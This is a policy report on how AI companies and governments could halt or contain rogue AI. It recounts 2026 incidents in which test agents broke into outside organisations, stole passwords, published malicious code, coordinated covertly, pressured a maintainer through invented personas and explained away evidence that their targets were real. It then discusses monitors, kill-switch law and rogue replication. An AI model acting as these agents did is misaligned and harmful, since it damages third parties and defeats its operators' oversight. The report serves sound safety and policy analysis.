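All these incidents happened during tests of models' hacking abilities, for which testers had switched off some safeguards. The models targeted real people and organisations while trying to complete the tests. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a later assessment by Anthropic, and the *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

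| Incident | Who noticed | How long it took | How it ended | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI after eight days | OpenAI stopped the tests, then shut down the models over ten days | Theft of passwords and private code; some private data made public |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in a second review | About seven months | Over before Anthropic found it | Break-ins at outside organisations |
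| Three other Claude models, from April | Anthropic, in its first review | Up to three months | Over before Anthropic found them; one model had stopped itself | Theft of passwords and user data; deleted records |
| AISI's test, mainly Claude Mythos 5, 25–28 July | AISI's security team | Three days | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert | None |

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents, which were supposed to work alone. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders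 of its security response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. It later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried similar new monitors on its own past incidents, they missed the one it found most worrying, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. In that incident, the model published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 systems ran it before the library's automatic checks removed it about an hour later.

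Victims will not always raise the alarm either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Its first review, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January case. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first blamed the set-up, because Claude had been told that the tests had no internet access when they did. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. All these incidents look like deviation, the lowest level on Apollo Research's scale of loss of control, because the operators could stop the models once they knew what was happening.

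### Tracing the system to its operator

Hugging Face caught the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. A rule that removed open-weight models would have left them without this tool.

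The company closed the security holes, replaced stolen passwords, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public. It could remove the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down, because they were running at OpenAI.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

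Both companies wanted to find the answer and could share what they knew. If the agents had belonged to a criminal group or a foreign military, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to ask.

### Cutting it off and cleaning up

AISI's response shows how quickly an operator can act once it takes an alarm seriously. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July and isolated the machines within the hour. Later that day, the institute cut off all user access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The volunteer maintainer of a software project had also helped by refusing to accept malicious code, despite pressure from fake people invented by one agent.

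In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders they had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every version of the model family responsible, but on 29 July it found one more, which was getting little use. Although OpenAI owned all the machines involved, it took ten days from the first alert to find this last version. An operator that wants to be able to shut a model down therefore needs an up-to-date list of where it is running.

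Stopping one model doesn't remove what it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In the British test, an agent left public instructions on GitHub that later agents found and followed. AISI worked with GitHub to clean up.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The incident that led to the company's September pause came less than a month after it announced this rule. If the alert in that incident counted as severe, staff missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. That would remove the delay but make false alarms more disruptive, and the shutdown could still fail, as an automatic one did in September.

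Operators can't count on a model to stop itself. One of Anthropic's research models abandoned its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points in the test. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to quit its task and finding no way to do so. Giving a model a way to quit is easier than most other precautions.

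### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu pointed out in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) that American companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their AI systems. In July, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create that duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely.

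The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the response would have to be proportionate. A covered incident could involve at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage from behaviour nobody intended, but it could also be interference with a shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the operator did not intend.

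A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This would give companies clearer rights than Anthropic had in June. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, about what Anthropic spent daily on computing in 2025.

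The bill covers only models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. It would miss a secret model that a company uses only in-house, a rich start-up with no sales yet, and anything made available only for academic or non-commercial use. An order also could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The secretary could widen some of these definitions every year.

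Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer might reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out. It would be better to remove the doubt, since every incident in the table above began in a test.

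Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face incident. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, which also helps explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a better objection in the same article. Thierer doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with an intrusion, and expects companies to do only the legal minimum.

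Thierer is probably right about speed. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in June or July, and the Department of Homeland Security would have known even less than the company did. The power would be more useful against an operator that knew about a problem and refused to act. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, but it would give them 15 days, which is much too long for an emergency.

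The bill is still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants to pass it before then.

### A system copied to many machines

The Kill Switch Act assumes that someone can still shut the AI down. That may not hold in rogue replication, where an AI obtains its own weights, copies them to outside computers, and buys or steals the computing it needs to keep running. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes studied this threat for METR in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to it for a sufficiently capable model. They thought AI agents could pay for large numbers of chips through fraud and hide by spreading across many small sites.

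In 2025, AISI divided self-replication into smaller tasks and tested models on them in a benchmark called RepliBench. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have become much better at hacking since then, as the 2026 incidents show. But Anthropic reported that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents, and there seems to be no confirmed case of a frontier model escaping to run on its own.

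The size of these models makes escape harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a running copy needs at least 13 chips. At $3 an hour each, they would cost over $900 a day. Cloud companies could look for customers who rent that much hardware and can't say who they are. But a copy that isn't running fits on an ordinary hard disk and uses no power.

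Investigators would have to find every copy of the AI, because any copy they missed could start again. If they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for ten copies, 37% for 100 and less than 0.01% for 1,000. Acting in the first hours, while there are fewer copies to find, therefore matters more than searching thoroughly later.

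### Disconnecting the internet and other last resorts

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider drastic action against every computer at once. In November 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined three methods that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

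A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics far below. The United States set one off about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, and it knocked out streetlights in Hawaii. The pulse reaches only as far as the horizon, about 2,200 kilometres away from that height, so each explosion would cover some 15 million square kilometres. Reaching all the world's land would take at least ten explosions, and realistically many more, and some shielded machines would still survive. The explosions would also damage power grids and hospital equipment, and Russia or China might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

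No single authority can turn off the internet. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about Vermeer's research, explains that there are too many undersea cables and backup routes for anyone to cut them all. Even if a shutdown succeeded, copies of the AI would still be on disk when the network came back. During the shutdown, banks, hospitals and shops would struggle to operate. So would the people hunting for the AI, because they need the network to share findings and send out repairs.

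The world economy produces about $300 billion a day. If a shutdown halved that and had a one in ten chance of stopping the AI, it would be worth doing only if the AI would otherwise cause more than $1.5 trillion of damage for each day the shutdown lasted. By this rough calculation, a shutdown would be justified to stop a system that was about to kill millions of people, but not one committing fraud to pay for its chips.

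The government could use AI tools to search for the rogue copies or use up the computing power they need. This would do less damage at first, but it would release another capable AI onto other people's machines, where it might be just as hard to control.

Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as disconnecting one data centre, which is less disruptive. OpenAI did something similar when it blocked outside connections from the affected part of its research systems. An operator can do this only while it knows where the AI system is running.

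### Hesitation and missing plans

The people responsible may also hesitate. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff didn't know the cause and tried to fix the system while it was still running, and one of their fixes made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An AI company's staff would face the same temptation to keep a profitable service running while they looked for the fault. In June, OpenAI's staff let even a test continue.

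The decision would be harder still if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a poor backup if it has the same fault. Essential services would do better to keep a second supplier, or staff who can manage without AI for a few days.

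Governments have done some planning. The US cybersecurity agency held two exercises on AI with companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025, mainly about sharing information voluntarily. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal guidance on cyber incidents to cover AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would create a position in the Commerce Department to receive reports of incidents, including loss of control, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

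*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible" against a rogue AI that had spread so widely. Participants wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

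An exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, since its designers choose the scenario. But Hugging Face's experience in July showed that the problem of assigning blame is realistic. If the target had been a power grid and suspicion had fallen on China, the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September might have been the quickest way to avoid a disastrous mistake.

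Other researchers have argued for preparing earlier. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges officials to plan for a crisis caused by AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes putting the avoidance of a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026) warned that similar incidents would follow.

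The United States still doesn't seem to have a public plan that sets out who would call whom, who could order a company to act immediately, and how officials would check that every copy was off. The government could test such a plan cheaply by asking each large developer, without warning, to switch off one model everywhere, and timing how long it took.

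## How AI companies resist restrictions

Almost every way of stopping AI needs a government willing to act, and AI companies have the money and connections to discourage governments from acting. A few sources of the companies' strength are weaker than they look, and others protect the chatbots already on sale but not the next model. These limits are a reason to doubt the view, which some people hold, that the companies are already too entrenched for anyone to stop.

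### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. They reported $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A watchdog group's total is higher, at $7.5 million, because the companies account for their spending differently. These sums are small for such large companies. Anthropic's lobbying budget for the quarter would have paid for about two and a half hours of its computing in 2025, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

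The totals also leave out some of the most effective persuasion. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk stalled the plan for an industry-funded regulator by talking to the president.

Elections cost much more. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

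| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because the group spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, and well over 90% of House members who seek re-election usually win. Most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The group also can't count on the winners' support. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

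Leading the Future's best-known success was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. The group spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent $15 million on the other side, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The campaign also angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

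An AI company can block a new law more easily than it can get one passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators from January. Most bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto from President Trump would take 67. The industry therefore needs only 41 senators to block most bills, or 34 if the president vetoes the bill.

### Attempts to override state laws

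The industry wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, but this effort too has lacked the votes. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and 99 senators voted to remove the proposal from a budget bill (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he set up a team of government lawyers to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous". By May 2026 several other parts of the order had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's.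 Butler, who runs a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

Lawsuits can pressure a state into changing an AI law even without a ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and the state replaced it in May before any judge had decided. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since legislators had already delayed the original law once.

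In March the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo independent audits every six months and pay fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

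Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws in a narrower set of areas, and Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws, and a Democratic Congress is less likely to do so.

AI companies mainly argue for a single national law by saying that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small businesses. This argument is reasonable for rules on age checks or labelling, but weaker for rules on frontier models, because few companies develop such models and the laws of California and New York are similar.

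The wording of a federal law matters a lot to people who want to halt AI. If the law set a maximum for how strictly states can regulate AI, a state couldn't ban dangerous training, even if Congress had done nothing to restrict that training. But the White House's plan and the FRONTIER Act would both leave general laws in place, so Florida could probably continue its consumer-protection case against OpenAI.

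### An economy that relies on AI

OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A government that took away their chatbots would be unpopular, but most proposals for a halt would leave today's models in use.

Investors are a bigger obstacle, because they have paid for growth that depends on better models. Large technology companies expected to spend $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, equal to about 2.5% of annual American output, although they spend part of it abroad. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That overstates the country's dependence on this investment, since many of the chips were imports, which don't add to American output.

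David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Sacks had a policy to defend, but the worry is sensible. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion in October 2026, and lost roughly $1 trillion of that within days when Huang resigned as chief executive. An enforced halt to frontier training would presumably do more damage than a scandal, including to the pension funds of Americans who have never used a chatbot.

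This dependence makes a sudden halt harder than a gradual one. A government could limit the damage by announcing restrictions in advance or by letting companies keep building data centres to run existing models. But those data centres would leave the companies with more chips for a later race, as Forethought warned about Plan A.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces also use AI, and a dispute in 2026 tested how much the Pentagon and Anthropic needed each other. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down in February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to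 cut commercial ties with it.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth about as much as it spent on ten days of computing in 2025. It worried more about the contractors, and warned that the label could cost it billions of dollars, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Removing Claude was a practical problem for the Pentagon because staff had built it into their work. The Pentagon planned to finish removing it by 30 September, seven months after the order.

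Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won in court. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin also found that officials had misunderstood how Claude works. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a separate designation under a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

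Anthropic and the Pentagon could each do without the other. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, its most powerful customer, and still went public in November in the largest share offering in history. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies sell similar models. It could not switch to a rival if every developer had to halt, so it would have much more reason to oppose a general halt than to protect any one company.

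The appeals court held that officials could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. Anthropic's ability to restrict its model therefore counted against the company as a supplier, even though most proposals for preventing uncontrolled AI rely on developers having that ability.

### Who controls the companies

Shareholders can sometimes force a company to change course, but they have very little power at Anthropic. Fortune described its voting structure in October, when the company filed to sell shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven founders hold it through their own company, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

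Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stock, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

Public shareholders can sell their shares, and they can sue if Anthropic misled them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh the public good against profit. Investors who together hold $2 million of its stock can sue directors for failing to do this. Public shareholders can't replace most of the board or vote to stop a training run.

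Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't vote to stop AI development, or to continue it if the founders decide to stop. Amodei delayed the next model without asking them, and the directors could defend a longer pause as part of their legal duty. Other developers are also controlled by a few people. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have one at Google's parent company, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A campaign aimed at ordinary investors is therefore unlikely to stop any of these companies, but a conditional pause would need the agreement of perhaps a few dozen people.

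### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes for 40 years without approving any new major airline. Passengers paid higher fares as a result until Congress ended the controls in 1978.

Sacks has accused Anthropic since October 2025 of using fear to bring about something similar. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Amodei published his legislative outline in November 2026, Sacks called the outline obvious "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small companies with custom models. Sacks is a technology investor, so he has interests here too.

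If audits cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.2% of what it spent on computing in 2025. A start-up with a budget of $20 million would have to spend half of it on audits, but it would usually be exempt, because California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That much computation would take about 70 million hours on an H100 chip at the speed assumed earlier, and would cost more than $200 million at $3 an hour.

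Sacks's objection is stronger for companies that fine-tune somebody else's large model. If a threshold counts the original training, it could impose a frontier developer's duties on a small business. Legislators could put most of the duties on the original developer, but that would discourage companies like Meta from releasing open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's models.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the fullest case for the capture theory. It is a column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. The column points out that Amodei wants the government to help competitors discuss how fast each moves. It also objects that he proposed METR as an evaluator although Anthropic's investors fund much of the AI safety movement, and that his September essay didn't mention legal liability for harm.

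Amodei has since answered the last point. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, he wrote that complying with a new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. It would also probably not want officials to be able to block its training runs, especially after the June order.

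Other parts of Amodei's programme do suit Anthropic, which already follows several of the rules he wants to make law. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese rivals with little harm to his own company. The charge is therefore a fair warning about how to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are insincere, let alone false. Legislators could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by choosing the evaluators themselves.

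The political scientist David Karpf sees Amodei's self-interest as a reason for a more powerful regulator, which he considers the answer to regulatory capture. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can punish a bank. On this view, the companies' proposals are too weak.

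### Public requests and private lobbying

Critics also accuse the companies of privately trying to weaken the rules they call for in public. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. Time magazine published the document in June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was travelling the world calling for regulation.

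Brockman gave $25 million of his own money to Leading the Future in 2026. On 30 November he and Altman published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One can want federal limits on superintelligence while opposing state laws, but the essay names no government role or means of enforcement, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. Bores has said that OpenAI's proposals are vague and that the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it has worked with both parties and with states across the country, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

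Anthropic has been more consistent, with exceptions. In a 2024 open letter, it asked California legislators to amend a safety bill, SB 1047, to remove the power to penalise developers before any harm had happened. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei now wants the federal government to have a stronger version of the power that Anthropic asked California to drop from the bill.

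In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal bill that would pre-empt some state laws, although it had broadly opposed pre-emption. One of its senior policy staff later retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it has always been willing to accept pre-emption in exchange for rigorous federal rules. Curi also reports that Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October. One official called this "hiding the ball", while Anthropic said it had waited until its reviews were complete.

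These examples are better evidence that AI companies are inconsistent than that they systematically deceive people. Lobbying filings can't show which is true, because they list the subjects a company discussed but not what it asked for. OpenAI's latest filing, for example, mentions safety oversight, but the company could have been arguing for more or less of it.

Voluntary promises may also have eased the pressure on Congress. At the September meeting, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Nobody can enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

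### What voters want

Public opinion is the best evidence that AI companies can be restricted. A Gallup poll published in September 2025 found that 80% of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", "even if it means ..." (cited in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The wording is useful because it includes a tradeoff, but the question was about keeping rules, not stopping development.

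A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, addressed that question more directly. In October 2025 the institute reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute has an interest in the result, and combining the two answers makes the total larger.

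In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. The 56% includes voters who were thinking about their electricity bills, as many supporters of the local limits on data centres were.

Candidates who criticised the industry did well. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Democrats did well generally that year, so AI can't explain all of these results. But they should worry a legislator who was counting on the industry's money for protection. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, and state governments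 can act without the support of 60 senators.

### Tobacco and the ozone layer

Governments have restricted rich industries before. When the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, about 42% of American adults smoked, and tobacco companies had loyal allies in Congress. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from television and radio in 1971. In the 1990s states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the cases exposed documents showing that companies had long known about the danger. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The share of adults who smoke has since fallen to around 11%.

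Tobacco regulation raised worries about capture too. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law still restricted the company, because it banned most flavoured cigarettes and gave officials power over the product for the first time.

The industry that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, accepted restrictions much faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest producer, resisted limits for more than a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on a treaty to cut production in 1987, and DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company expected to sell the replacements.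 The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join and paid poorer countries to switch.

Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

| Condition | Tobacco | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists had measured the harm | Yes | Yes | Partly; they have documented break-ins but can only forecast a catastrophe |
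| The public supported restrictions | Increasingly | Yes | Yes for safety rules, less clearly for a halt |
| Evidence from the companies themselves | Yes, through lawsuits | Little | Yes, often volunteered |
| A few companies dominated | Yes | Yes | Yes at the frontier |
| Producers had something else to sell | Not at first | Yes | Partly |
| Others could detect cheating | Mostly | Yes, from the air | Partly for chips, poorly for research |

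Three conditions that helped bring about restrictions on tobacco already hold for AI: public support for rules, admissions by the companies themselves, and a small number of leading producers. But more than three decades passed between the Surgeon General's report and the tobacco settlement with the states, and cigarettes are still legal. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would need restrictions to come at a speed closer to that of the ozone treaty.

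Anthropic and OpenAI can't give up frontier models as easily as DuPont gave up CFCs, which made up 2% of its sales. If governments let the companies keep selling their existing models during a halt, the companies would have an income and less reason to fight it. Their investors would still lose the growth they had paid for.
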